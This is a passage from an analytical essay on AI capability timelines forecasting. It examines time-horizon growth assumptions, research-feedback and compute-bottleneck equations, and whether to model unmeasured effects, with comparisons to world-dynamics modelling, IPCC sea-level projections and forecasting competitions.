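| 1 to 4 years, against 1 to 4 weeks | 0.7 | 13% | 62% |

No constant d fits both estimates. Lifland expected from his own coding work that the acceleration would become substantial at horizons between weeks and months, because a four-month project seemed to him to need much more planning and correction than a one-month one. He kept a constant d in the new model because he found no better function that was comparably simple. He chose 0.92 as its median, partly because 0.7 fitted the past poorly. The model therefore has more acceleration at short horizons than his intuition supports, and much less at long ones.

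titotal doubted the intuition even for people. He thought an amateur could do a week-long job by following tutorials and copying code, while a year-long job needs someone with years of experience. He was more sceptical still about language models, because they learn from huge amounts of data and there are far more examples of short tasks than of long ones. The forecasters had raised a similar concern in their original write-up. They noted that AI had so far relied more on knowledge than on general reasoning, and that each longer horizon might require a lot of training on tasks of that length.

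If this objection is right, d could be above 1. On a fixed budget, developers who train an AI by letting it attempt tasks can run only half as many attempts if each takes twice as long. Each doubling will therefore need more expensive training than the last, unless planning skills transfer well enough from day-long tasks to month-long ones that developers don't need many month-long examples. The disagreement is about how well AI generalises from shorter tasks, and Lifland already assumes in his estimates that it generalises well.

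He also questioned what would cause the improvement. In the 2025 model's superexponential case, the horizon grows from 1,000 to 10,000 working years in about five weeks, even with research at its 2024 pace. If an AI succeeded on perhaps 40% of the longer tasks, its successor five weeks later would succeed on 80%, with hardly any change in chips, data or staff. A person might study for years before starting such a project. The equivalent for an AI would be retraining, which he expected to take much longer than five weeks.

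Those lengths are far beyond the forecasters' thresholds, but a smaller version of the problem remains within the range they use. The same curve takes 13 months for the first tenfold increase, from 15 minutes to 150, but only 3.4 months to go from one working year to ten. Anyone who defends d = 0.9 has to explain why the later tenfold increase would need only about a quarter as much progress.

### When does research feedback accelerate?

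The argument for research feedback makes no assumption about time horizons. Let S be software efficiency, meaning how much developers get out of a given amount of computing power, and let R be research effort. Kwa's simpler model for METR uses a standard equation from the economics of innovation:

S′ = R × S^(1 − b).

S′ is the speed at which S increases, and b measures how quickly further improvements become harder to find. Dividing both sides by S gives the growth rate:

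S′/S = R × S^(−b).

With R constant and b = 0.5, each doubling of S multiplies the growth rate by 2^(−0.5), or 0.71. The same research effort produces slower progress because researchers have already found the easier improvements.

Now suppose AI does all the research on a fixed stock of chips. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (2026) considers the case where better software only reduces the compute needed to run AI. When S doubles, the company can run twice as many AI researchers. They may not produce twice as much research, since some will duplicate each other's work, so let R be proportional to S^a. The growth rate is then proportional to S^(a − b), so it rises over time only if a is greater than b.

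With a = 0.6, twice as many AI researchers produce 1.52 times as much research. The outcome depends on whether this outweighs the greater difficulty of finding improvements:

| Effect on the growth rate | b = 0.5 | b = 0.8 |
|---|---|---|
| More research after one doubling of S | × 1.52 | × 1.52 |
| Improvements harder to find | × 0.71 | × 0.57 |
| Net effect of one doubling | × 1.07 | × 0.87 |
| Net effect of ten doublings | × 2 | × 0.25 |

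If the first doubling takes six months, the eleventh takes three months when b = 0.5 and two years when b = 0.8. The feedback from better AI to more research is the same in both cases, but progress accelerates only when b = 0.5. In that case a/b is 1.2, which is also Davidson and Houlden's median estimate of the returns to research.

When b = 0.5, each doubling takes about 7% less time than the one before, and infinitely many would fit into seven and a half years. Aghion, Jones and Jones, in *Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth*, call growth that reaches infinity on a finite date a Type II explosion. In a Type I explosion, the growth rate rises without limit but stays finite on every date. No real software can become infinitely efficient, so the equation can hold only up to some limit, which it doesn't specify.

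Feedback brings the milestone forward even when b = 0.8. Five doublings after full automation, the growth rate has fallen by half. If research effort had stayed constant, it would have fallen to a sixteenth, so progress at that point is eight times as fast with feedback as without.

### Human tasks and scarce chips

A timelines model also has to cover the years before AI does all the research. Aghion and colleagues show that if people still have to do some tasks, and nothing substitutes well for their work, the scarce human labour limits the whole process. Suppose AI takes over 90% of research tasks and stops there. People can then put ten times as much labour into each remaining task, but that gain comes only once. If improvements keep getting harder to find, the long-run growth rate doesn't change.

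Continuing automation is different, because people can keep concentrating on fewer tasks. In Aghion and colleagues' model, if AI takes over a constant fraction of the remaining tasks each year, growth is faster but stays at a steady rate, without an explosion. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) models the share of tasks left to people as shrinking at a rate that depends on software improvements. The slower of two processes, growth in effective compute or the removal of tasks that only people can do, eventually limits how strongly research responds to better software. Research can accelerate before AI does everything, but only if AI takes over new kinds of work fast enough.

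A shortage of chips for experiments weakens the loop even after full automation, because better software doesn't give a company more chips. Suppose research effort depends on labour and computing power, each with an exponent of 0.3. Doubling both still gives 1.52 times as much research. If the number of chips is fixed, only labour doubles, so a is 0.3 instead of 0.6. With b = 0.5, each doubling of S then multiplies the growth rate by 0.87 instead of 1.07, so growth slows rather than accelerates.

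*Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) considers a worse case, in which labour and computing power are poor substitutes for each other. Research effort then has a ceiling that adding AI researchers cannot raise. Near the ceiling, *a* is close to zero, so growth accelerates only if *b* is negative, which means each improvement makes the next easier to find. If that were true, human researchers could produce an explosion without AI.

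The AI Futures Project's answer to the shortage of chips is research taste. Lifland told AXRP that, as he recalled, unlimited coding labour would speed up software progress about fifteenfold in the new model before experiments became the bottleneck. Better taste gets around part of that bottleneck, because making each experiment twice as valuable is equivalent to doubling the computing power for experiments. The condition for acceleration has the same form as before, except that a now measures how much research effort increases through better taste. The reply is coherent, but taste also has a limit, and the reply works only if taste improves quickly enough as software improves.

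### Do the models count one acceleration twice?

The 2025 model applied research feedback on top of a superexponential horizon curve, and titotal described the result as "doubly squished". His five-week example made him suspect that the two accelerations overlap. The model already included faster research elsewhere, and he could not see what else would make reliability improve so suddenly.

The two accelerations are separate in the equations, because research feedback changes how fast effective compute grows but does not change d. Both can happen at once, so a model should include both.

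A forecaster can still double count when choosing the numbers. Suppose d is 0.9 and the first doubling takes 4.5 months. After six doublings, the next one needs 2.4 months of progress at the original pace. If AI has meanwhile made overall progress twice as fast, it takes 1.2 calendar months. A forecaster who looked only at dates would conclude that each doubling takes about 20% less time than the last and set d at 0.8. If they then added research feedback to the model, they would count its effect twice.

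The AI Futures Project's simplified curve on the *AI 2027* website was meant to have each doubling take 15% less time than the last (d = 0.85), although the simulation used 10%. The curve did not model research feedback separately, and the AI Futures Project later said that one could view the higher figure as a crude allowance for it. Using d = 0.85 in the full model would therefore count that feedback twice.

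The forecasters did not derive the simulation's 10% from dates in this way, but intuition can also mix up the two effects. Someone who imagines an AI with a one-year horizon may think a two-year horizon is easy to reach partly because they picture the AI helping to build its successor. Lifland's later estimates reduce this risk because he compared the difficulty of tasks, not the time between models. The objection gives forecasters a reason to check where their value of d came from, but not to drop either mechanism.

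### Direction, shape and size

If the premises of the infinite-horizon argument hold, horizons eventually outgrow every exponential, but d could still be very close to 1 over the range that matters. Lifland gives superexponential growth a roughly 90% probability in the newer model, but that includes values of d such as 0.99. At d = 0.99, the 16.3 doublings from 15 minutes to 10 years need as much effective compute as 15.1 doublings that each need the same amount as the first. A forecaster can therefore accept the argument and still expect almost exponential growth until AI automates coding.

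The shared-skills argument is more informative about the shape of the acceleration than about its size. If planning becomes the main difficulty somewhere between weeks and years, doublings should get easier mostly in that range, which fits a delayed onset better than a constant 10% reduction from the start. The argument's only support for the size of the effect is one forecaster's intuitions about coding projects. Lifland did not consider them very strong evidence, but he gave them substantial weight because there was so little else.

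We need few assumptions to predict the direction of research feedback's effect, because AI that does useful research brings the milestone forward whether or not a exceeds b. Under the equation, doublings also get steadily shorter or steadily longer once AI does all the research. The size of the effect depends on a, b and the supply of chips for experiments. Researchers can at least look for evidence on these before AI does all the research, whereas nobody can time people on thousand-year tasks.

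## Is leaving a dynamic out the same as assuming it has no effect?

A modeller who can't measure an effect has to guess its size or leave it out. Those who favour including research feedback and accelerating horizon growth argue that leaving an effect out is no more cautious, because it is also a guess. A model without research feedback still produces a date, and that date is right only if AI never speeds up research by more than it does now, which few people on either side of the dispute believe.

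Jay Forrester, the MIT engineer who founded system dynamics, argued that leaving out factors modellers know to be important is "equivalent to saying they have zero effect", and that zero is probably the only value they know to be wrong. He made the argument in *Models*, a chapter of his book *Industrial Dynamics* (Forrester 1961), about system dynamics models, which simulate companies and economies as sets of quantities that influence one another over time. Many people thought nobody could build such a model without first measuring everything in it, and Forrester said this attitude led modellers to drop important factors such as the intangible influences on managers' decisions.

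The argument works best when the direction of an effect is clear and only its size is unknown. Research feedback is close to this case, because AI that does useful research can only bring the milestone forward. An effect of zero is therefore at the low end of the plausible range.

Accelerating horizon growth is harder to fit into Forrester's argument, because its "no effect" value, d = 1, has plausible values on both sides. Shared planning skills would push d below 1, and expensive training on long tasks would push it above. Reaching Lifland's threshold of a 10-year horizon takes 37 months of progress at d = 0.9, 73 months at d = 1 and 168 months at d = 1.1. A forecaster who thinks d is as likely to be above 1 as below it should keep a median of about 73 months but use a much wider interval than if d were fixed at 1. Leaving the dynamic out would make this forecaster overconfident, but it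 wouldn't make their median too late.

### What does a straight line assume?

A fitted trend already includes the effects of any feedback that was present when the data was collected. Programmers at AI companies were using AI tools in 2024, and any help they got from them is part of the measured growth in time horizons. Extending the trend without adding research feedback therefore assumes that AI's contribution will stay at its past level, which is less extreme than assuming that AI contributes nothing.

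In the 2025 model, with Lifland's central values and exponential horizon growth, a superhuman coder is 77 months of progress away. That progress would take 73 calendar months if the progress multiplier stayed at its starting value, which makes overall progress 5% faster, and 50 if the multiplier grew as he expected. The objection is right about what omission assumes, but the starting multiplier shortens the forecast by only four months here, while its growth shortens it by another 23. A forecaster who expects AI to become much more useful to researchers can't rely on the old trend to include that growth.

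The objection also counts slightly against the model, because if the measured doubling time already reflects a 5% speed-up, the simulation includes that speed-up twice. Correcting this would add about two and a half months to the 50.

Extending a trend also makes other assumptions, such as that research effort will keep growing at the same rate. In the equation Kwa used for METR, the growth rate of software efficiency S stays constant only if research effort grows as fast as S^b, where a higher b means that improvements get harder to find at a faster rate. Suppose b is 0.5 and research effort grows by 50% a year. Software efficiency then grows by a factor of 1.5^(1/0.5), or 2.25, every year. If growth in effort slows to 20% a year, the yearly growth in software efficiency eventually falls to a factor of 1.44.

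Growth in this equation is steadily exponential only when two opposing changes, more research effort and harder problems, happen to balance. Anyone who extrapolates that growth assumes that companies will keep adding staff and chips as quickly as before. If they can't, the extrapolation is too fast, and some of the research done by AI will only make up for the shortfall. A forecaster who rejects research feedback as speculative but keeps the extrapolation is still relying on an unmeasured claim about future research effort.

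Such a balance broke down in American oil production. *All Models Are Wrong* (Sterman 2002), a later MIT modeller's defence of Forrester's methods, describes how better exploration and drilling let production keep pace with a rapidly growing economy for about a century. Estimates of the recoverable oil in the lower 48 states rose from less than 20 billion barrels in 1910 to as much as 600 billion by 1960. Depletion continued throughout, but improving technology more than offset it. Production peaked in 1970 and had fallen by more than half when Sterman wrote, despite periods of record prices and drilling. An exponential fitted in 1950 would have included both effects without showing that depletion was about to overtake improving technology.

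### Making the adjustment where others can see it

The AI Futures Project makes a more practical version of the argument for inclusion. When titotal objected that the project's model was too complicated for the few data points available, the project agreed that simpler models are better, other things being equal. But it said it would want to adjust the result by intuition anyway for many of the dynamics a simpler model would leave out, and it thought putting them in the model as numbers was more transparent.

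Suppose a forecaster extends a trend to 2031, then moves the forecast to 2029 because AI will probably speed up research. A critic has little to examine in that two-year adjustment. If the forecaster instead builds the same adjustment into a model, the critic can question why the multiplier starts at 1.1, ends at 8.5 and follows a particular curve in between.

Critics can find errors in a coded model that they could not find in an intuition. In 2025, titotal could run the forecasters' code, and his objections to the speed-up curve led them to a programming error that had moved their median by about nine months. The group had offered to pay for critiques, and it gave titotal and another critic $500 each.

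Lifland applies the same reasoning to personal decisions, such as whether to go to law school. Law school is expensive at the start, and its benefits come over a long career. If someone ignores advanced AI when making this decision because it is speculative, he argues, they are in effect assuming that it is far away.

The transparency was uneven, however. With Lifland's inputs, the two 2025 models had medians in 2027 and 2028, but his own overall median was 2030. He set it later mostly because he expected the factors missing from the models to slow AI down more than they sped it up. titotal describes the overall forecast as a subjective adjustment for geopolitics and macroeconomics and notes that the forecasters gave no further information about it. Critics could therefore inspect the accelerations line by line, but not the slowdown of between one and three years, which rested on intuition.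 The group has since said that this adjustment was in the right direction. Its own argument for transparency implies that it should have included more of the slowdown in the model.

### What if only the accelerations go in?

titotal anticipated the defence that a good model should contain everything that affects the pace of AI. He replied with a list of things the 2025 model left out: the supply of data, economic growth, regulation, total investment, public uptake of AI, and the number and distribution of talented people at AI companies. A modeller would have to predict each of these and also how they interact. He thought that this needed more evidence and conceptual rigour than the forecasters had.

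Every model leaves some effects out, and the direction of those effects matters more than their number. If some would move the forecast date earlier and others later, they may roughly cancel. But if a modeller has searched harder for accelerations than for slowdowns, each acceleration they add can make the forecast worse, even if it is real, because the slowdowns that would offset it may still be missing.

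The AI Futures Project's revisions suggest that this may have happened. With Lifland's central values and accelerating horizon growth, the corrected 2025 model gives mid-2027 for a superhuman coder, or September 2028 without research feedback. The replacement model gives December 2031. If the later date is closer to the truth, which nobody knows yet, the old model would have been more accurate without research feedback, even though the group still believes that feedback is real. Removing it would have partly compensated for the slowdowns the model left out.

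The replacement model adds several of the omitted dynamics, and its limits on chips and staff partly cover the investment and talent items on titotal's list. It has no separate input for training data or regulation, so a forecaster who expects either to become a serious constraint still has to adjust the date by hand. Some missing effects could make the date earlier. For example, a very capable AI might earn enough to pay for more chips than the projections allow.

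The bias is a reason to look for slowdowns as carefully as for accelerations. It could also justify leaving an acceleration out for a while, if the modeller knows that the model also lacks an equally large slowdown. But then the modeller is relying on two errors to cancel, and should say so.

### When is a guess worse than zero?

A guess at an effect's size can be further from the truth than zero, even if, as Forrester remarked, zero is known to be wrong. The guess is closer than zero only if it has the right sign and is less than twice the size of the true effect. If research feedback will save 12 months, leaving it out makes the forecast off by 12 months. A guess of 20 months is better because it is off by only 8, but a guess of 30 is off by 18, which is worse than leaving feedback out.

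If the direction is right, an estimate one-tenth the size of the true effect is still slightly better than zero, but an estimate more than twice the size of the true effect is worse than zero. A modeller who knows the direction of an effect and little else therefore has good reason to include it but keep it small.

The bug in the 2025 model's code shows that including an effect can produce a larger error than leaving it out, judged by what the forecasters believed. Halfway to the milestone, the code produced a progress multiplier of 3.06 instead of the intended 1.87, an error of 1.19. If the model had left out AI's help, the multiplier would have been 1 and the error 0.87.

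Over the whole forecast, the code still came closer to what the forecasters intended than leaving the acceleration out would have. With exponential horizon growth, the 77 months of progress take 50 calendar months under the intended formula and about 40 under the faulty one. The faulty formula was therefore off by about ten months, while omission would have been off by 27. This comparison doesn't show whether the intended formula was itself accurate.

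Modellers can reduce the danger by using a range of effect sizes that includes small ones. The 2025 model did this for the progress multiplier, but not for d until Lifland's May update. In almost all of the original runs, horizon growth therefore either did not accelerate or accelerated strongly, and a value such as d = 0.95 had zero probability.

### Forrester's defence and Nordhaus's attack

Forrester qualified his argument in ways that matter for AI forecasts. He wanted models to improve people's understanding of how a system behaves, for example whether it is stable, grows or oscillates. He did not think they could predict its exact state on a future date, and he did not expect that to change in the foreseeable future. He also distinguished precision from accuracy, because writing an equation forces modellers to state a belief precisely but does not make it true. He wrote that if people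 accept only models that predict a specific future condition, a model must be accurate as well as precise.

A timelines model predicts when a specific condition will occur. Forrester's defence therefore supports using such a model to learn how much the predicted date depends on d or the progress multiplier, but it gives much less support to the date itself.

He also had a rule for estimated values. The modeller should run the model across the range that almost certainly contains the true value. If the model's behaviour hardly changes, a rough estimate will do. If it changes a lot, the modeller should measure the value, find a way to control it, or redesign the system and the model so that it matters less. By this rule, d needs better evidence, because changing it alone can move the AI Futures Model's forecast for an automated coder from 2028 to 2049.

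Forrester later applied his methods to the whole world. His 1971 book *World Dynamics* simulated population, industry, pollution and natural resources over more than a century. *The Limits to Growth*, a 1972 study by Donella Meadows and colleagues, built on it and projected that population and industry would collapse within a hundred years if growth continued unchanged. The Yale economist William Nordhaus attacked Forrester's model in a 1973 paper, *World Dynamics: Measurement without Data*.

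Nordhaus's complaints were more specific than the title, which suggests that he objected to any model with unmeasured parts. In an interview in *On Growth* (Oltmans, 1974), he said that *World Dynamics* cited no scientific studies, even where they existed. He also said that Forrester assumed population grows faster as people become richer, while almost all the empirical research found the opposite. Nordhaus changed this assumption in a simplified version of the model and found that the simulated world became richer than ever if population stayed about constant or declined slightly.

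Nordhaus also objected to what Forrester had left out. One omission was technological progress. Researchers had found that output per unit of input grew by 1.5% to 3% a year over the previous century, which multiplies it by between 4 and 19 in a hundred years. A model without technology holds it constant. Forrester had also left out prices, so people in his model kept using scarce resources without saving, recycling or substituting anything. Nordhaus was in effect using Forrester's own argument against him, because leaving technology out of a model means assuming that nobody invents anything.

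Forrester, Low and Mass (1974) replied to Nordhaus in *The debate on World dynamics*. An outside assessment, *On Accuracy, Precision and the Real World* (Allen, 1975), written for the research organisation RAND, was closer to Nordhaus's view. Allen concluded that Forrester and Dennis Meadows, a co-author of *The Limits to Growth*, had generally overstated how suitable their model was for making policy.

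*Lethal Model 2* (Nordhaus 1992) found that the Meadows team's 1992 update left the structure of its model almost unchanged. In the updated model's basic scenario, food production per person peaked in 1994 and then fell by 40% over three decades. Those decades have passed, and the world produces more food per person than in 1994. The team had reported that collapse was by far the most frequent outcome in thousands of runs, but those runs shared the same structure, so they also shared any mistakes in it. Nordhaus still warned that earlier false alarms were no reason to dismiss environmental dangers.

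Three decades after the original dispute, Sterman turned the charge of omission against DICE, an influential model of the economy and the climate that Nordhaus had built in the early 1990s. In DICE, 36% of carbon dioxide emissions disappear almost at once, and the rest drains from the atmosphere at a constant rate, staying for 120 years on average. Real oceans and forests absorb carbon less readily as they fill up. Leaving this out of DICE meant assuming that they could absorb any amount of carbon forever. Sterman reports that even a basic correction increases the warming from a given amount of emissions, which weakens Nordhaus's conclusion that carbon taxes should be low.

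Nordhaus also left out obstacles to trading emission permits, although he called them important. Including them would have made emission cuts more expensive in the model, so leaving them out strengthened the case for cuts. Sterman thought the model's assumptions as a whole still favoured doing little.

Forrester's phrase "zero effect" is therefore too simple a description of omission. Leaving out a limit on carbon sinks gave them infinite capacity in DICE, while leaving out technology kept productivity constant in *World Dynamics*. The assumption a modeller makes by omitting something depends on the rest of the equation, so they have to work it out in each case.

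Sterman accepts Forrester's principle but says the people who use it must also test how sensitive their results are to every assumption, including the choice of what to leave out, and use proper statistics wherever numbers exist. He called the failure to do so "sloppy and lazy". Nordhaus's most damaging complaint was that Forrester ignored available data, which by Sterman's standard would be decisive if true. The complaint applies less to research feedback or very long time horizons, because the forecasters had hardly any direct data on them in early 2025.

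### Rapid ice loss and the height of the sea

Sea level projections are a better parallel, because climate scientists really did lack the evidence they needed. In 2007 the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the United Nations body that assesses climate research, projected a rise of 0.18 to 0.59 metres by the 2090s across its emissions scenarios. The IPCC left out future rapid changes in ice flow from Greenland and Antarctica because it thought scientists understood them too poorly to estimate a likelihood or an upper bound.

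The IPCC assumed that the increased ice flow of 1993 to 2003 would continue at the same rate, rather than setting it to zero, just as someone who extends a horizon trend assumes that AI's help stays constant. As an illustration of what might be missing, it calculated that the upper ends of its sea-level ranges would rise by 0.1 to 0.2 metres if the flow grew in proportion to warming, and it could not exclude larger values.

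A constant rate soon looked too low. The IPCC's next report, in 2013, estimated that Greenland's average ice loss had risen from 34 billion tonnes a year in 1992–2001 to 215 billion in 2002–2011, and Antarctica's from 30 billion to 147 billion. Scientists now understood rapid ice flow well enough for the IPCC to include it in its projections. Under high emissions, the IPCC now projected a sea level rise of 0.52 to 0.98 metres by 2100. Rapid ice flow contributed about 0.12 metres, similar to the 2007 illustration, to a central estimate of 0.63 metres for the last two decades of the century. Leaving it out had made the earlier range too low, but that accounted for only part of the increase.

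Some scientists then proposed a much faster mechanism, marine ice-cliff instability. Floating ice shelves hold back many Antarctic glaciers. If a shelf disintegrates, it can leave an ice cliff standing in the sea, and a cliff rising more than about 100 metres above the water may collapse under its own weight. Where the ground slopes downwards inland, each collapse exposes a taller cliff, which collapses in turn. Like research feedback, this process would sustain itself once it began, and nobody has observed it across a whole Antarctic glacier basin.

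In *Contribution of Antarctica to past and future sea-level rise* (2016), Robert DeConto and David Pollard added the mechanism to an ice-sheet model to try to explain why sea level was many metres higher in past warm periods. In their simulations, Antarctica alone raised sea level by more than a metre by 2100 if emissions stayed very high.

In *Revisiting Antarctic ice loss due to marine ice-cliff instability* (2019), Tamsin Edwards and colleagues reanalysed these simulations and found that the model could reproduce the past sea levels, and the ice loss since 1992, without collapsing cliffs. Even with cliff collapse, the most likely contribution under very high emissions was 0.45 metres. Without it, the 95th percentile was below 0.43 metres. In 2021, DeConto and other colleagues published new simulations that kept cliff collapse but constrained it with more observations. Their median contribution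 from Antarctica under very high emissions was about 0.34 metres.

The IPCC's 2021 report left the mechanism out of its main projection, which gave a likely sea level rise of 0.63 to 1.01 metres by 2100 under very high emissions. The report separately described a low-likelihood storyline in which the rise approaches 2 metres. Forecasters could report unobserved accelerations in AI research in a similar way.

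| Projection for high emissions | What it covers | Rise by about 2100, in metres |
|---|---|---|
| IPCC, 2007 | All sources, ice flow kept at recent rates | 0.26 to 0.59 |
| IPCC, 2013 | All sources, with rapid changes in ice flow | 0.52 to 0.98 |
| DeConto and Pollard, 2016 | Antarctica, with cliff collapse | More than 1 |
| Edwards and colleagues, 2019 | Antarctica, with cliff collapse | 0.45 (most likely) |
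| DeConto and colleagues, 2021 | Antarctica, with cliff collapse | 0.34 (median) |
| IPCC, 2021, main range | All sources, without cliff collapse | 0.63 to 1.01 |
| IPCC, 2021, storyline | All sources, with cliff collapse and other rapid ice loss | Approaching 2 |

The baselines, scenarios and exact end dates differ, so the rows are only roughly comparable.

Later work has made a rapid chain of collapses look less likely this century. In 2024 Mathieu Morlighem and colleagues used three ice-sheet models to simulate Thwaites Glacier, one of the most exposed in West Antarctica. Even when they removed its ice shelf completely, the cliffs didn't go into runaway collapse before 2100. The glacier could still retreat quickly for other reasons, and the result doesn't settle what happens after 2100.

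The 2007 omission made the range too low by perhaps 0.1 to 0.2 metres. The 2016 inclusion may have caused a larger error. If Antarctica's contribution turns out to be the 0.34 metres that DeConto and colleagues estimated in 2021, a projection of more than a metre was at least 0.66 metres too high, and a projection that ignored Antarctica altogether would have been closer. This comparison relies on a later model rather than an observed outcome, but it shows that including a physically plausible effect at the wrong size can make a forecast worse.

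Climate scientists had advantages in correcting these errors that AI forecasters lack. Satellites measure the flow of ice, and scientists can test a model of collapsing ice cliffs against earlier warm periods in the geological record. AI forecasters have no earlier period in which machines did most of the research to test their models against. The contributions to sea level are also mostly additive, so a mistake about Antarctica changes the total by about the size of the mistake. An error about research feedback compounds, because the feedback multiplies progress that already depends on earlier feedback.

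The IPCC could also leave out the disputed mechanism because the rest of its projection rested on well-understood physics, such as the expansion of warming water. An AI forecast has no comparably well-understood basis. Even without either acceleration, it depends on a guess about the time horizon a superhuman coder needs.

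## Do unmeasured components make a forecast worse?

METR's original series of time horizons had 11 data points. An exponential curve has only two parameters, a starting horizon and a doubling time, which leaves nine points to test the fit. In a simplified version of the 2025 horizon-extension model, titotal counted six parameters: the starting horizon, the first doubling time, the reduction per doubling, the threshold for a superhuman coder, and the progress multipliers at the start and end. The full version has nine, the benchmarks-and-gaps method adds about five, and Lifland's May 2025 update added more. With about 14 parameters and 11 points, very different curves could pass through every point exactly.

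titotal agreed with METR's researchers, who had declined to fit anything more elaborate than an exponential. He warned that a complicated model that doesn't justify its complications risks overfitting or "smuggling in the answer you want". These are separate faults, and a defence against one is no defence against the other.

### Fitted numbers and guessed numbers

Overfitting happens when a modeller tunes parameters to data so closely that the curve follows the noise. If one of METR's 11 AI models did well by luck, a flexible curve will bend to fit that result, which can make the forecast wrong by years. The remedy is more data or fewer adjustable parameters.

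Lifland and Jurkovic chose most of their parameters by judgement rather than tuning them to the 11 points. An overfitted curve would also have matched the past closely, whereas titotal complained elsewhere that theirs matched it badly. The AI Futures Project can therefore reject the charge of overfitting, but only by conceding that most of the numbers are judgements. More data can correct a guess only if someone compares the two. Publishing every guess, as the group does, makes the judgements easier to criticise, but it wouldn't help a model that had been tuned to noise.

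One step of the benchmarks-and-gaps method shows both problems. To estimate when AI would match the best human score on METR's RE-Bench tasks, the forecasters fitted an S-shaped curve to past scores, but chose its ceiling themselves, a third above the best human score. When titotal fitted the ceiling to the data too, it came out close to the scores AI had already reached, so the curve predicted that AI would never match the best human. There were too few data to locate the ceiling, and the forecasters' guess was more sensible than the fitted value.

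However, the simulation didn't use their curve either. The curve gave an 80% interval from early 2026 to early 2027, but Lifland entered September 2025 to January 2031 by hand, and Jurkovic entered August 2025 to November 2026. The AI Futures Project replied that its write-up had shown these adjusted forecasts, and later clarified the text. Readers who saw a fitted curve could still easily have overestimated how much the data determined the result.

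Forecasters who share a model can still differ widely, which is the best evidence that their forecasts depend on judgement. FutureSearch (2025), which co-authored the April 2025 forecast, expected superhuman coders to take about three times as long to arrive as the other forecasters did. *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, August 2026) gives three separate forecasts for an automated coder. The median is January 2030 for Lifland, November 2027 for Kokotajlo and January 2029 for Halstead. Kokotajlo's 90th percentile is April 2030, and Lifland's is October 2070.

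A forecaster can build in the answer while acting in good faith. They might run a simulation, get 2045, and recheck the inputs that seem doubtful until the date seems reasonable. With a dozen inputs, there is nearly always one to adjust. Lifland guarded against this for one input by estimating the difficulty of long tasks without checking what his answers implied for d.

Having fewer inputs leaves fewer chances to do this, but one input is enough to move the date a long way. Someone who extends a straight line from o3 still has to choose how fast horizons will keep doubling. The line reaches METR's threshold around the end of 2028 at the long-run pace, but in mid-2027 at the more recent pace of one doubling every four months.

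### How rough can a guess be and still help?

A single guess at an unmeasured effect may be lucky or unlucky, so statisticians judge a policy of guessing by how large its errors are on average. They usually square each error before averaging, so missing by four years counts four times as much as missing by two.

Including an unbiased guess at an unmeasured effect improves a forecast when the guess's standard deviation is smaller than the effect itself. Suppose a real effect brings the milestone forward by two years. A model that leaves it out is always off by two years, for a squared error of 4. If forecasters include guesses that are correct on average but have a standard deviation of three years, their average squared error is 9, so they would do better to leave the effect out. If the standard deviation is one year, the average squared error is only 1.

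Bias adds its square to the mean squared error. If the guesses have a standard deviation of one year but are two years too large on average, the total is 1 + 4 = 5, which is again larger than the error from leaving the component out.

Forecasters can also include only part of a guess. If those whose guesses scatter by three years use 30% of each guess, they underestimate the effect on average but scatter much less. Their squared error falls to 2.8, which is lower than if they included the whole guess or left it out. Nobody knows the best percentage in advance, because it depends on the true effect, but forecasters should usually move a very uncertain estimate towards zero.

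In the 2025 model with exponential horizon growth, including research feedback made the forecast date 27 months earlier. The group later changed how it modelled feedback and experiments, which moved the date by about three years. That suggests an error at least as large as the effect of feedback, so including feedback at full strength may not have improved the single best-guess date.

But a timelines model outputs a distribution, which changes the argument. Suppose a trend points to 2034 with a standard deviation of two years, and a forecaster thinks an acceleration will bring the date forward by two years, with a standard deviation of three. If the errors are independent and follow a bell curve, the combined forecast is 2032 with a standard deviation of √(2² + 3²), or 3.6 years. The 80% interval widens from 2031–2036 to 2027–2036, with almost no change at the late end, and the probability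 of arrival before 2030 rises from 2% to 29%.

The table shows how this affects accuracy if the true effect is two years. The last column shows the probability each forecast typically gives to the correct date, relative to omission, which is set at 1.

| Treatment of the effect | Squared error | Probability given to the true date |
|---|---|---|
| Left out | 4 | 1 |
| Guess that scatters by 3 years, treated as exact | 9 | 0.54 |
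| The same guess, with a wider interval | 9 | 0.91 |
| Date left unchanged, with an equally wide interval | 4 | 1.11 |
| Guess that scatters by 1 year, with a wider interval | 1 | 1.47 |

Treating a rough guess about an unmeasured effect as exact is the worst option. Widening the forecast's interval removes most of the damage, and when the guess is this rough, widening the interval without moving the median works best. An unmeasured effect can therefore belong in a forecast even when nobody can estimate it well enough to improve the median.

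### Simple and complex methods when the outcome is known

Researchers have compared simple and complex methods on thousands of forecasts whose outcomes they could check. Kesten Green and Scott Armstrong reviewed 32 papers that made such comparisons in *Simple versus Complex Forecasting* (2015). None found, on balance, that complexity improved accuracy, and in the 25 papers with numerical comparisons, complexity raised errors by 27% on average. Green and Armstrong had long argued for simple methods. They defined simplicity by whether a forecast's users can easily understand how it was made, not by the number of parameters.

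*Golden Rule of Forecasting*, which Armstrong, Green and Andreas Graefe published the same year, recommends conservative forecasts, which it defines as forecasts consistent with all relevant knowledge about the past and present. It therefore doesn't support extending the trend and leaving out everything else. Under its 28 guidelines, forecasters should use all important variables and reduce estimated effects that are uncertain. They should also be cautious about a trend when the forecast extends further ahead than the data go back, or when known causes conflict with the trend.

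By these guidelines, a modeller should include research feedback but make it smaller than their best guess. The guidelines give less support to accelerating horizon growth, because both its direction and its size are uncertain. They give no more support to a straight line that extends six years of data ten years ahead, and a conservative forecaster might expect growth to slow.

Later evidence was more favourable to complexity. Since 1982, Spyros Makridakis and his colleagues have run competitions in which entrants forecast large sets of data, such as company sales and economic statistics. In the early rounds, sophisticated statistical methods did no better than simple ones. The fourth competition, in 2018, used 100,000 time series. Slawek Smyl, then at Uber, won by combining a simple smoothing method with a neural network. His forecasts were nearly 10% more accurate than a benchmark that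 averaged three simple methods. The six entries that used only machine learning all did worse than that benchmark.

In the fifth competition, in 2020, entrants forecast Walmart's sales 28 days ahead, and machine learning won clearly. The best entry beat the best simple benchmark by about 22%. But only 415 of more than 5,500 teams beat that benchmark, so most teams that tried something more complex made their forecasts worse.

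The winning methods could be trained on tens of thousands of related series and tested on data they hadn't seen. Forecasters of AI have a single short series and no earlier case of automated research, so the success of complex methods gives little support to a model with 14 inputs set by judgment. The success of simple methods doesn't transfer easily either. Simple methods do well when the near future resembles the past, and competitions on monthly sales can't settle the dispute over whether it will for AI.

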